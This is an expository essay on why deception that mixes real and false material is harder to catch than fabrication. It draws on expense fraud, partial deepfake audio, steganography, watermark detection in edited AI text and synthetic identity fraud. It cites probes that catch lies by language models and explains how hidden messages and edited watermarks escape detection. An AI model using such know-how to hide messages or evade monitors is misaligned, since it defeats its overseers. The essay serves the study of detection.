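# Why deception that mixes real and false material is harder to catch than fabrication

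## What mixed deception is and how its detection is measured

Mixed deception alters, adds to or selects from authentic material. A fraudster opens a bank account with a real Social Security number and a false name. A leaker slips one forged page into a bundle of real stolen documents. A witness tells a true story with one false sentence in it. In wholesale fabrication, by contrast, the deceiver invents or generates the whole item, such as a person who does not exist or a recording of a conversation that never took place. Whether mixed deception is harder to catch matters to auditors, fact-checkers and forensic analysts, and more recently to people who supervise AI systems by reading a model's answers or step-by-step reasoning for errors and misconduct.

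Mixing is common. The Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* examined 225 items that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in the first three months of 2020. It classed 59% as reworkings of existing and often true material, and 38% as complete fabrications. The sample includes only items that fact-checkers found and chose to write up, so it doesn't show how much they missed. Most experiments on lying, however, have treated an account as either wholly true or wholly false. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) points out that real accounts can fall anywhere from 0% to 100% false.

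### Three ways of mixing

For example, an employee might return from a month of travel and file 50 receipts. Forty-eight are genuine and unaltered. On the other two, she has changed a digit, so that a $30 taxi ride reads $80 and a $140 hotel bill reads $740. A colleague files 50 receipts for a trip he never took, all of them made with an image generator.

The employee has altered genuine items. She could instead have inserted a false one by adding an invented dinner to her real receipts. She could also have misled the accountant by selecting which papers to file. If a hotel refunded one night of her stay and she filed the bill without the refund, every paper in the envelope would be genuine, but the accountant would still wrongly believe that the company owed her for that night. This is a misleading truth, a statement or selection of statements, each true, that leads the audience to a false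 belief. Reframing is similar, but it puts a false label on a true document, as when she files a real receipt for a birthday dinner as client entertainment. There is then a false statement to find, but it is in the label rather than on the receipt.

Fraud examiners make similar distinctions. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) survey of investigated cases, separates overstated, fictitious and mischaracterised expenses, and adds multiple reimbursement, where someone claims twice for one purchase. The Reuters Institute's pandemic sample has examples of each kind of mixing. Somebody edited pictures of bananas into a news segment to suggest that bananas cure COVID-19. A widely shared post combined sound advice about washing hands with the false claim that 26 or 27 degrees of heat kills the virus. A real photograph of vegan food left on an otherwise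 empty shelf was presented as pandemic panic buying, but it was taken in a Texas shop in 2017, before a hurricane. Mislabelled images and videos like that one made up 24% of the sample, which contained few doctored ones.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses the categories fabrication, omission and exaggeration for lies by language models. Exaggeration corresponds roughly to altering and omission to selecting, but "fabrication" here means a direct factual lie, a looser idea than wholesale fabrication.

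The false share, written ε, is the fraction of an item that is false or synthetic. Two of the 50 receipts in the employee's report are false, so ε = 2/50 = 0.04. For her colleague's report, ε = 1. The number depends on what one counts. If $650 of the $5,000 she claims is false, ε by money is 0.13. By printed characters, the false part is two digits among thousands. Counting receipts is simplest here. For speech, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*, divide the length of the generated segments by the length of the recording. Their recordings also include synthetic speech with real segments spliced into it, so mixed deception can be mostly false. In the experiment by Loconte and Kleinberg, about a thousand people rewrote a true account of an event in their lives to include lies, then marked the lies. The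 typical rewritten account was about one-third false.

It also matters whether we count documents or claims. According to a survey in PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*, some employees have used AI to recreate a lost receipt. If the purchase was real, the claim is true even though the receipt is entirely synthetic.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

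Suppose the company runs every expense report through a program that gives it a suspicion score, and staff investigate any report that scores above a threshold. In a year the company receives 1,000 honest reports and 20 deceptive ones. The program flags 15 of the deceptive reports and 30 of the honest ones. Its detection rate, the fraction of deceptive items flagged, is 15/20, or 75%. Its false alarm rate, the fraction of honest items wrongly flagged, is 30/1,000, or 3%. Even with this low false alarm rate, 30 of the 45 reports that staff investigate, or two out of three, are honest, because honest reports far outnumber deceptive ones.

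Staff can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the program's performance in one number. It equals the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen deceptive report above a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

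A detection rate quoted without its false alarm rate can badly mislead. Moustafa and colleagues tested several probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on conversations in which the model had instructions to convince a user of something that contradicted its own established belief. One of the probes caught 90% of the lies. Its AUROC was 0.44, a little worse than guessing. Those two figures can only go together if the probe also flagged at least half of the honest answers. (If *f* is the false alarm rate, the area under the curve is at least 0.90 × (1 − *f*), so *f* cannot be below about 0.51.)

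AUROC also has a weakness, because it includes thresholds nobody would use. Two very different programs can both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first gives half of all deceptive reports a very high score and scores the other half at random. The second gives every deceptive report a slightly raised score, so that honest and deceptive scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If a company with thousands of honest employees can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 1%, the first program catches about half of the deceptive reports and the second catches about 9%.

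Speech researchers mostly use the equal error rate instead. They move the threshold until the fraction of fakes missed equals the fraction of genuine recordings flagged, then report that fraction, with lower values meaning better detection.

### One verdict or fifty

All of these measures can apply to a single verdict on the whole report or to 50 verdicts, one per receipt. Judging each receipt is a form of localisation, which means finding which part of an item is false, not only detecting that some part is.

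A program can be good at judging whole reports and poor at judging single receipts, or the reverse. Say it flags the employee's report because of a smudged but genuine lunch receipt, and passes both of the altered ones. Its verdict on the report is correct, but it has made three mistakes on the receipts and found none of the fraud. Now say it wrongly flags one receipt in every honest report, and one flagged receipt is enough to flag the report. It then judges 98% of the honest receipts correctly and every honest report incorrectly. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey of machine learning on sets of items. They conclude from earlier studies that the best classifier for sets is rarely the best for the items in them.

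Whether one bad item makes the whole set bad depends on the subject. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (Cheplygina, Tax and Loog, 2014) contrasts a biomedical article, which is relevant to a gene if one paragraph is, with a social website, which does not become a site about security because one page describes its security settings. An expense report is like the article, because two altered receipts are enough to make the whole report dishonest. But sometimes no single item is bad. A receipt for dinner in Chicago and another for dinner in Denver at the same hour may each look genuine, but one person can't have eaten both dinners. Catching this takes a joint check, which tests whether the parts are consistent with each other rather than whether each is genuine. If the check fails, the checker knows that something is wrong but not which part.

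Locating the fake parts of a recording can have a much higher error rate than detecting that it contains any. The best detector that Zhang and colleagues built in 2022 had an equal error rate of 0.49% on whole recordings and 12.84% on 20-millisecond slices. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (Rimon, Gal and Permuter, 2026) reports a lower rate of 6.55% for slices, with 0.58% for whole recordings. But a slice that short holds little evidence, and localisation is almost trivial for a complete fabrication because every slice is fake. A poor localisation score therefore does not show that mixed items escape detection more often than fabrications do.

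### What "harder to catch" can mean

People who call mixed deception harder to catch may mean that the same detector does worse on mixed items than on fabrications, that the best detector for mixed items is worse than the best detector for fabrications, or that mixed deception goes undetected for longer in practice. Evidence for any one of these claims is not evidence for the others, as fake speech shows unusually clearly.

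In *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained one detector on wholly synthetic speech and another of the same design on mixed recordings, then tested both on both kinds. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a detector built on a large pretrained speech model, and also trained one version with labels marking which segments were fake. The equal error rates were as follows.

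| Year | Training material | Tested on wholly synthetic speech | Tested on mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wholly synthetic | 2.65% | 15.96% |
| 2021 | Mixed | 5.38% | 6.19% |
| 2022 | Wholly synthetic | 0.83% | 14.19% |
| 2022 | Mixed | 0.77% | 0.64% |
| 2022 | Mixed, with fake segments marked | 0.90% | 0.49% |

In both 2021 and 2022, the detector trained only on wholly synthetic fakes did far worse on mixed ones. In 2021 the best detector for mixed speech also had a higher error rate (6.19%) than the best detector for wholly synthetic speech (2.65%). By 2022 the best result on mixed speech was slightly better than the best on wholly synthetic speech. The 14.19% figure alone doesn't prove that mixed speech is hard to detect, because it reflects what the detector was trained on.

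How long a deception survives in practice is a separate measure, because it depends on who is looking and how hard. Across the 2,402 frauds in the ACFE's data, the median scheme ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median expense scheme ran for 18. The figures do not show whether real receipts giving cover to false ones explain the extra six months, because they do not separate the duration of schemes that used altered documents from that of schemes that used invented ones. Both methods were common. Of all the frauds, 39% involved newly created physical documents and 33% involved altered ones, with some cases possibly counted under both. Expense frauds are also small, with a median loss of $36,000 against $104,000 overall, which may be enough to explain why they go unnoticed for longer. Tips brought 43% of the frauds to light, so survival depends a good deal on whether colleagues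 report what they know. The data also include only frauds that were eventually caught.

Counts of flagged items similarly leave out deception that goes undetected. According to AppZen figures reported by PYMNTS, AI-generated receipts rose from none of the fraudulent documents flagged on the expense-software company's platform in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. Employees may have moved from altering receipts to generating them, or AppZen may have become better at spotting generated ones. The percentage does not include altered receipts that went unnoticed.

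### Four views

One explanation for why mixed deception is hard to catch is that a small false part gives too weak a signal. For example, a checker can miss two altered receipts among 48 unaltered ones. If so, detection should get worse as the false share falls, and improve when the checker examines parts separately instead of averaging over the whole.

Another possible explanation is that the true parts pass the checks. An accountant who has confirmed that the hotel exists and that the employee stayed there sees little reason to check further. If so, which parts are genuine should matter more than how many, and mixed deception should work best against checks that test exactly the parts the deceiver left unchanged.

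There may also be no false statement to find, as with the missing refund. Even a perfect check of every statement should then miss a misleading truth, and the only remedy would be to learn what the deceiver left out.

The opposing view to all of these is that mixing leaves evidence that pure invention does not, such as a digit in the wrong typeface or the hotel's own copy of the bill, which still shows $140. If so, mixed items should be easier to catch than fabrications wherever the checker can run a joint check or get the original.

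## The view that a small false part gives too weak a signal

If an accountant draws one receipt at random from the employee's report, the chance of drawing one of the two altered ones is 4%. The other 96% of the time, the receipt is genuine and even the most skilled accountant will find nothing wrong with it. A draw from the colleague's report always produces a fake. Genuine material dilutes the signal in this way for every checker, and basic statistics can be used to calculate by how much.

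### How mixing shrinks the difference

We can treat genuine and fake receipts as coming from two sources, each of which produces any given receipt with some probability. The total variation distance (TV) between the sources is half the sum, over every possible receipt, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same receipt. Someone who sees a single receipt, with even odds on its source, does best by guessing the source more likely to produce it, and is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) uses the same distance to measure how well a sender can hide from an eavesdropper that she is transmitting.

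With a TV of 0.9, the best possible accuracy is 95%. Now suppose the second source is mixed, producing a fake with probability ε and a genuine receipt otherwise. If the genuine source produces receipt *x* with probability P(*x*) and the fake source with probability Q(*x*), the mixed source produces it with probability (1 − ε)P(*x*) + εQ(*x*). This differs from P(*x*) by ε(Q(*x*) − P(*x*)). Every difference in the sum is therefore multiplied by ε, and so is TV. If ε is 0.1, TV falls to 0.09 and the best possible accuracy to 54.5%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

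That figure already assumes the best possible use of the receipt, so better technique can't raise it. But it applies to a single receipt, and an accountant usually has the whole report.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a program gives each receipt a suspicion score. Scores average 0 for genuine receipts and *d* for false ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a fraction ε of the *n* receipts in a report are false, the scores add up to ε*nd* on average, compared with 0 for an honest report. The total has a standard deviation of √*n*, so the deceptive report's average total is ε*d*√*n* standard deviations above that of an honest report.

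With 100 receipts and *d* = 2, this number is 20 if every receipt is false and 2 if one in ten is. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the program catches essentially every wholly false report but only about 64% of the mixed ones. A mixed report would need 10,000 receipts to reach 20. The number of receipts needed grows as 1/ε², so halving the false share quadruples it.

More material may not help if honest reports differ, for example because some employees photograph their receipts badly. If the average score of an honest report varies with standard deviation τ, the program's result becomes ε*d*/√(1/*n* + τ²), which can never exceed ε*d*/τ. With *d* = 2, τ = 0.2 and an unlimited supply of receipts, the result approaches 10 for a wholly false report, which is still unmistakable, but only 1 for a report with a false share of 0.1. This is perhaps the best argument for the dilution view, since real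 checkers rarely know exactly what honest material looks like.

However, adding up all the scores is often a poor way to use the evidence. Suppose the ten false receipts among the 100 are adjacent, as they might be if they all came from one invented weekend. The program can instead total the scores in each run of ten adjacent receipts. The run containing the false ones totals 20 on average, and the standard deviation of a ten-receipt total is √10, so that run is about 6.3 standard deviations above zero. An honest report has 91 such runs, and the highest of them will seldom exceed about 3 standard deviations by chance. The program now catches nearly all the mixed reports, compared with 64% when it added up all the same scores.

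This scan works less well if the false receipts are scattered, but then it may be enough to look for a single extreme score. Suppose a report has 100 receipts, and one is a blatant fake with an average score of 5. The fake raises the total by only half a standard deviation. At a 5% false alarm rate, a program that adds up the scores catches about 13% of such reports, while one that looks only at the highest score catches about 96%. So if a checker examines every part separately, a small false share protects the deceiver only if each false part is also hard to tell from a genuine one.

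### Checking a sample

Many checkers don't examine every part. If the accountant picks 10 of the 50 receipts at random and examines them perfectly, the chance of missing both altered ones is (40 × 39)/(50 × 49), or about 64%. If 25 were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.03%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false receipt, the accountant would need to check 39 receipts if 2 were false, but only 5 if 25 were.

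Here each false receipt gives as strong a signal as it could, and the deception survives only because nobody looked at those receipts. The accountant can fix this by checking every receipt or choosing the sample better. Suppose the accountant makes ten draws, and each receipt's chance of being picked in a draw is proportional to its amount. The altered receipts read $740 and $80 in a $5,000 claim, so each draw has an 83.6% chance of missing both, and the chance that all ten miss both is about 17%. The employee gains most by inflating large bills, which are the ones this method is most likely to pick.

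### The square root law

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary file, for example by slightly changing the brightness of some pixels in a holiday photograph. It is a form of altering, and researchers have closely studied how much a sender can change without being detected. If the sender changes *m* of *n* pixels, then ε = *m*/*n*, and the pooled result ε*d*√*n* becomes *md*/√*n*. The risk of detection therefore stays constant if *m* grows in proportion to √*n*. At the same risk, a photograph with 100 times as many pixels can hold a message only about 10 times as long.

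Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves the square root law for a simple model in which the pixels are independent, each takes one of two values, and hiding a message alters each with the same small probability. Some detector approaches perfect accuracy if the message grows faster than the square root of the number of pixels, while every detector becomes nearly useless if it grows more slowly. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to files in which each element depends on the one before it. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real hiding methods and found that the performance of the detectors of the time followed the law.

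This supports the dilution view only in part. A larger file can hide more changes, but they must make up a smaller share of it. A checker who pools the evidence will eventually catch someone who keeps altering the same share, however small. According to Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) in *Information Forensics and Security*, the practical rule is that a sender of *n* images must keep the total hidden message proportional to √*n* to avoid almost certain detection. An employee who inflates 4% of her receipts every month is in the same position if someone keeps the old reports and examines them together.

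The law depends on its assumptions, and there are several ways to escape it:

- **The altered files may match genuine ones exactly.** In the formula, *d* is then 0 and no amount of material helps. The safe message grows in proportion to *n*, and Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, derive how long it can be. This requires the sender to know the exact distribution of genuine files, which Barni and colleagues think nobody does for digital media.
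- **The checker may be unsure what genuine material looks like.** Che and colleagues studied a sender who hides a transmission in the noise of a channel. When the eavesdropper knew the noise level precisely, the safe message grew as √*n*. When the noise level could fall anywhere in a range, it grew as *n*. This is the same effect as τ in the expense example.
- **The sender may choose where to make the changes.** *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that the law is not usable as it stands because a plain image hides changes much less well than a textured one. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, describe earlier experiments with sets of up to 16,000 images, in which the safe message grew roughly as *n*^0.85. At that rate, 100 times as many images can hold about 50 times as long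 a message, not 10 times. Their explanation is that some images barely change a detector's score even when full, so a sender can put most of the message there.

The sender and the recipient must share a secret key that determines which pixels carry the message, and Ker shows that the key must grow at least in proportion to the message. With a shorter key, there are too few possible patterns of changes, and an accurate detector exists even for messages that would otherwise be safe under the law.

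This work compares larger alterations with smaller ones, and none of it compares altered files with wholly synthetic ones. It shows that the risk does not depend on the false share alone. Choosing which images to use can matter as much as altering fewer of them. In Dworetzky and Fridrich's analysis and experiments, a sender who used a different detector from the checker's to choose images could generally hide less, even if the sender's detector was better.

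### Watermarks in edited text

Some AI companies build a hidden statistical signal, or watermark, into the text their models write. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google does this for its Gemini models and that Anthropic has begun to do it for new Claude models. When a person edits watermarked text, the result mixes watermarked and unmarked words. Such mixed text is a good test of the dilution view because the mathematics of the signal is known.

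A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. In a widely studied scheme, the Gumbel-max watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens generate a number between 0 and 1 for every candidate. The model then picks the candidate with the best combination of high probability and high number. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers for the tokens in a text. They are spread evenly in human writing but tend to be close to 1 in watermarked text.

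Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, tested texts of 400 tokens at a false alarm rate of 1%. The standard detector caught 87.8% of unedited watermarked texts. When the researchers replaced a random 5% of tokens with synonyms, it caught 64.7%, and when they replaced the 5% with the strongest signal, it caught 30.2%. Dilution explains only a little of this drop. If the signal only shrank by 5%, the bell-curve arithmetic above would put the detection rate at about 84%. But the key uses each token to compute the numbers for the next few, so replacing one token spoils those numbers too. Both tests replaced the same number of tokens, so the difference between 64.7% and 30.2% comes entirely from which tokens the researchers replaced.

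Li and colleagues also worked out how much editing any detector can tolerate. They treat an edited text as a sparse mixture, in which a fraction ε of the *n* tokens still carries the signal and the rest are noise. They let ε shrink as *n*^(−*p*), so a larger *p* means heavier editing. They also let the model become more predictable, so that the combined probability of all candidate tokens except the most likely one shrinks as *n*^(−*q*). A larger *q* weakens the watermark, because the key has little influence on the next token when one candidate is almost certain to be chosen.

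For long texts, reliable detection is possible if *q* + 2*p* < 1 and impossible if *q* + 2*p* > 1. Standard detectors, which add up a score for each token, work only if *q* + *p* < 1/2. When *q* is close to 0, the two limits meet at *p* = 1/2, where ε is about 1/√*n*, as in the square root law. For more predictable text, the limits differ. With *q* = 0.4 and 10,000 tokens, the best detector needs about 6% of the tokens to keep their signal, while one that adds up scores needs about 40%. These figures ignore constant factors, which the theory does not determine. The researchers' test reaches the *q* + 2*p* < 1 limit by comparing the whole distribution of scores with the one expected from human text and looking for where they differ most.

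Such methods beat adding up the signals from all tokens only if some tokens stand out. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analysed a newer watermark that preserves more of the model's randomness. In its basic form, the key can raise any token's probability only by a limited factor, so no single token provides much evidence. The limit for the best possible detector is then *p* + *q* = 1/2, and adding up reaches it. If the design allows stronger signals from single tokens, detection becomes possible in more heavily edited text, but a scan at several scales reaches the new limit and adding up no longer does.

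Finding which tokens carry the watermark is harder than finding that some do. A hundred slightly suspicious tokens can together show that a text contains a watermark, although nobody could point to any one of them with confidence. Blanchet and colleagues distinguish three goals:

- **Detection** means establishing that some watermarked tokens survive. It requires *p* + *q* < 1 and 2*p* + *q* − α < 1, where α describes how quickly the supply of rare words grows with the length of the text.
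- **Discovery** means naming some watermarked tokens with almost no false accusations. It requires *p* + *q* < 1 and *p* < α.
- **Classification** means sorting nearly all tokens correctly. It is never possible in this model, because catching the weakest watermarked tokens always means accusing too many innocent ones.

When *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.3 and α = 0.2, for example, a checker can tell that the text contains a watermark but cannot reliably identify even one watermarked token. Rare words matter because a watermarked rare word has a number very close to 1, which seldom happens by chance. The results for discovery and classification apply to methods that judge each token by its own score. When the surviving watermark lies in unbroken passages, the scores of neighbouring tokens can reinforce one another, like those of the adjacent receipts in the scan.

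### Text that people and AI write together

Most AI-written text has no watermark that an outsider can check, so detectors have to rely on style. Mixed authorship is deceptive only when the writer breaks a rule or conceals the help. Some conferences, for example, let reviewers polish their reviews with AI (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026, *SnapJudge*). Either way, studies of mixed text test whether a smaller or lighter AI contribution is harder to detect.

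Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained three detectors on passages from mathematics-heavy papers to distinguish human writing from AI-polished and AI-generated writing. They set the false alarm rate at 0.005%, then measured how often each detector classified a passage as not purely human. One detector read LaTeX, the code authors use to typeset mathematics. Another read text extracted from the finished page, and the third, SnapJudge, read an image of the page.

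| Detector's input | Material | AI-polished passages flagged | Wholly AI-written passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX code | Proofs | 55.9% | 78.7% |
| LaTeX code | Prose | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Extracted text | Proofs | 32.6% | 76.6% |
| Extracted text | Prose | 65.5% | 78.7% |
| Page image | Proofs | 31.2% | 84.1% |
| Page image | Prose | 70.7% | 87.7% |

Polished text was harder to catch in every row, though for prose in LaTeX the difference was under one percentage point. The gap was largest for proofs, perhaps because a polishing model can change little in formulas. It also depended on the input, which suggests that some of the evidence in the LaTeX was lost in the finished page. The AI rewrote whole passages rather than adding a few sentences to human text, but it changed each sentence only slightly.

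*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of weakness. Its detector estimates whether AI changed each word and how large the change was. It multiplies the fraction of words affected by the average size of the change, which gives a quantity much like ε*d* in the pooled test. When users asked an AI to polish a larger proportion of a text, the average score rose from 0.040 to 0.183, almost entirely because the AI changed more words rather than changing each word more. The detector had an AUROC of 0.885 for telling changed words from unchanged ones, so it can still find much of the evidence in single words.

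The same study suggests that mixing can make detection only modestly harder. It uses macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms, averaged over the categories. A version of the detector trained on human, AI-edited and AI-written text scored 0.980 at separating wholly AI-written text from everything else, and 0.928 at separating text with any AI involvement from purely human text. Three older detectors, built only to tell human text from AI text, scored between 0.54 and 0.60 on both tasks. Their failure on edited text is therefore weak evidence about mixing, because they did about as badly at identifying wholly AI-written text.

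How human and AI text are mixed also affects how well detectors find the AI-written parts. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of English and Russian texts with every AI-written stretch marked. In some, an AI filled gaps in a human text or continued a text that a person had begun. In others, people edited a text that an AI had written. The researchers tested how well two detectors located the AI-written stretches, counting a prediction as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a real stretch. On a scale from 0 to 1, the better detector scored 0.838 for filled gaps, 0.855 for continuations and 0.733 for human edits of AI text. The other scored 0.826, 0.788 and 0.656.

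The edited texts began as entirely AI-written, so a small AI share is unlikely to explain why they were the hardest to detect. Filled gaps and continuations leave whole AI sentences intact, which a detector can scan for. Human editing breaks up the AI text and changes the patterns within it. Bao and colleagues similarly found that when professional writers edited AI text, their detector's score fell in 96.8% of cases, and it fell about three times as much inside the edited regions as outside them.

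Length had an even larger effect. Tolstykh and colleagues' detector found 84% of the AI-written stretches in texts of up to 200 words but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. In both cases, about 95% of the stretches it marked were correct. This looks like dilution, but longer texts also contained more separate AI stretches, and the detector may handle long inputs badly. The study doesn't show whether mixed texts as a whole escape detection more often than wholly AI-written ones. Its whole-text detectors caught between 92% and 98% of AI texts at a 1% false alarm rate, but they were tested only on texts written entirely by a human or entirely by AI.

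One result goes directly against the dilution view. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) tested the commercial detector Originality.AI on Arabic articles. The detector wrongly flagged 8% of the untouched human articles, and its overall accuracy of 96% on an even split implies that it caught practically all of the AI-written ones. The researchers then used AI models to polish 10% of each human article. If a 10% share gave a tenth of the signal, the detector should have passed most of these, but it flagged 88% of those polished by Mistral or Gemma-3. The researchers count these flags as errors because people wrote the articles, though a publisher that banned all use of AI would count them as successes. The rate was probably so high because the models changed words throughout each article, which left few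 passages unaffected even at 10%.

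## The view that the true parts pass the checks

People who investigate fraud and disinformation say that most checks test whether a part is genuine, so the genuine parts pass and the checker then trusts the false ones too. This would explain how an application that is mostly false gets through, which a weak signal cannot explain. Before opening an account, a US bank must collect at least a name, a date of birth, an address and a Social Security or other taxpayer number. If an applicant gives a child's real Social Security number and invents the rest, three of the four items are false, so ε = 0.75. Lenders still approve some of these applications.

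Trusting the rest of a claim because part of it checks out is a mistake, although an easy one to make. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a credit card. Of these, 980 are honest, 10 have invented every detail, and 10 have combined a real Social Security number with invented details. The bank checks only whether the government has issued the number. Honest and mixed applications pass 99% of the time (a few applicants mistype the number), but wholly invented ones pass only 10% of the time. About 981 applications pass, including 10 that are mixed and 1 that is wholly invented. The check has cut the share of wholly invented applications from 1% to 0.1% but left the share of mixed ones at 1%.

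An honest application is about ten times as likely to pass as a wholly invented one, but no more likely to pass than a mixed one. A pass is therefore good evidence against wholesale fabrication but no evidence against mixed deception. If the bank treats a pass as a general sign of honesty and skips some other check, mixed applications are more likely to succeed than if the bank had never looked up the number.

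### How a synthetic identity works

The best-documented example is synthetic identity fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes it as combining "fictitious and sometimes, real information" into a new identity. The fraudster applies for credit under that identity, and the lender asks a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of how people borrow and repay, for the applicant's file. The bureau has no file, so it creates one, which the next lender will find even if this one refuses the application.

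US law requires a credit bureau to create a file on a credit applicant whether or not anyone has confirmed that the applicant exists, according to the Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020). The file proves only that somebody once applied for credit, but lenders can mistake it for proof that the applicant is a real person.

The fraudster keeps applying for credit until a lender approves him. He then makes small purchases and pays for them on time, so lenders raise his credit limit. He may also get the synthetic person added to the account of someone with good credit, and that account's history often appears in the synthetic person's credit file. After months or years, he borrows as much as he can and disappears, which the industry calls a bust-out.

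By the time of the bust-out, the lender has a record of real payments, which adds many true parts to the one the fraudster started with, the number. The Federal Reserve cites a finding by the credit bureau TransUnion that lenders had written off, on average, fewer than 30% of the accounts that probably belonged to synthetic identities, and infers that the rest were behaving like normal customers for the time being.

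### Why nobody complains

In ordinary identity theft, the thief uses a real person's name and Social Security number. The victim sees unfamiliar charges and reports them, so the thief has to spend quickly. A synthetic identity has no victim watching the account. The number may have a real owner, but fraudsters prefer owners who seldom look at their credit records, such as children, elderly people and homeless people. In the Boston Fed's *Synthetic identity fraud*, a 2025 interview, the payments fraud expert Mike Timoney adds prisoners. He says a fraudster can use a child's number for 14 or 15 years before anyone discovers the fraud. Timoney rejects the idea that the crime is victimless, because the owner may eventually apply for a loan and find bad credit attached to the number.

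The lender sees a customer who has stopped paying. Its collections team looks for the debtor and finds nobody, and a longer search may cost more than it would recover, so the lender often records the loss as bad debt rather than fraud. It then has no reason to look for other accounts with the same number or address, which makes the next fraud easier. The credit bureau removes the unpaid debt from the file after seven years, and the fraudster can then try to use the identity again.

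Sometimes the complaint comes from the fraudster, who tells the bureau that the synthetic person was a victim of identity theft and asks it to delete the bad debt. The bureau must delete the debt if the lender misses a short deadline for investigating. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* reports that lenders wrote off 12.5% of accounts at an early stage when the borrower had previously had a bad debt removed this way, compared with 3.7% of similar accounts. Some of those borrowers were probably real people who made false claims about their own debts, so the figures don't measure synthetic identities alone.

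### Estimates of the losses

The newest estimate, from TransUnion, is that US lenders had $2.4 billion at risk from synthetic identities at the end of June 2026, including $1.5 billion in car loans (Pogorelec, 2026, *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure*). These are potential losses, not money already lost. According to TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026), the estimates cover only the kinds of credit the company measured, so the true exposure may be larger. TransUnion sells fraud-prevention services and calculates the exposure with what Banking Exchange describes as a proprietary formula.

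TransUnion's figure for the end of 2024 was higher, at $3.3 billion. The fall could mean that there is less fraud, that lenders have already written off some of the bad accounts, or that TransUnion has changed what it counts.

Other estimates are hard to reconcile with TransUnion's. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* covers research by Datos Insights and Mitek Systems, an identity-verification company. They estimate that losses on US unsecured credit, which includes most credit cards and personal loans, rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025. TransUnion's estimate leaves only $0.9 billion for everything except car loans. It measures exposure on a single day rather than losses over a year, but the gap is still large.

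Estimates that go beyond lending are larger and disagree even more. The Federal Reserve put losses for US financial institutions at $20 billion in 2020, while Timoney recalled a figure of about $8 billion for around that year, rising to more than $30 billion by 2025. The Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* gives an industry range of $20 billion to $40 billion a year. The estimates differ partly because they include different losses. Nobody can count this fraud directly, either, because that requires first working out which unpaid debts belonged to people who never existed.

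### Checking the parts together

Checking details together can catch a false identity that passes when each detail is checked separately. The child's Social Security number is real, and somebody may have the invented name and date of birth, but the government has no record of all three belonging to one person. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) lets lenders check this through a service described in its *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. The lender submits a name, number and date of birth, and the service returns either a yes or a no with a list of the details that differ from the official record. It also indicates if the SSA has a record of the person's death.

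Unlike most joint checks, this one can also show which parts are false. The SSA holds the record for the number, so it can tell the lender that the name and date of birth are the false parts.

The right check has been available since 2008, but the earlier version of the service was too slow for many lenders. It required a signature on paper and usually took several days, according to the Federal Reserve, while lenders were moving to almost instant decisions. The electronic version began in June 2020 and has been open to any eligible company since February 2022. It costs $5,100 a year for up to 10,000 checks, or 51 cents each for a lender that uses them all. At the largest volume, up to 200 million checks, the price falls to about 3 cents each.

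Only financial institutions and companies working on their behalf can use the service, so a fraudster can still use a synthetic identity with, for example, a phone company. According to the Federal Reserve paper, the service was also for new accounts only. Experts wanted lenders to be able to check existing customers too, but the SSA replied that privacy law prevents it from disclosing information without the customer's prior consent. Bank accounts already opened under synthetic identities when the service began could therefore stay open.

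Joint checks can also reject honest people. A customer who applies as Bob may fail to match an official record that lists him as Robert, and the Federal Reserve notes that consumers can find such errors hard to correct. Its papers don't include a false alarm rate for the service.

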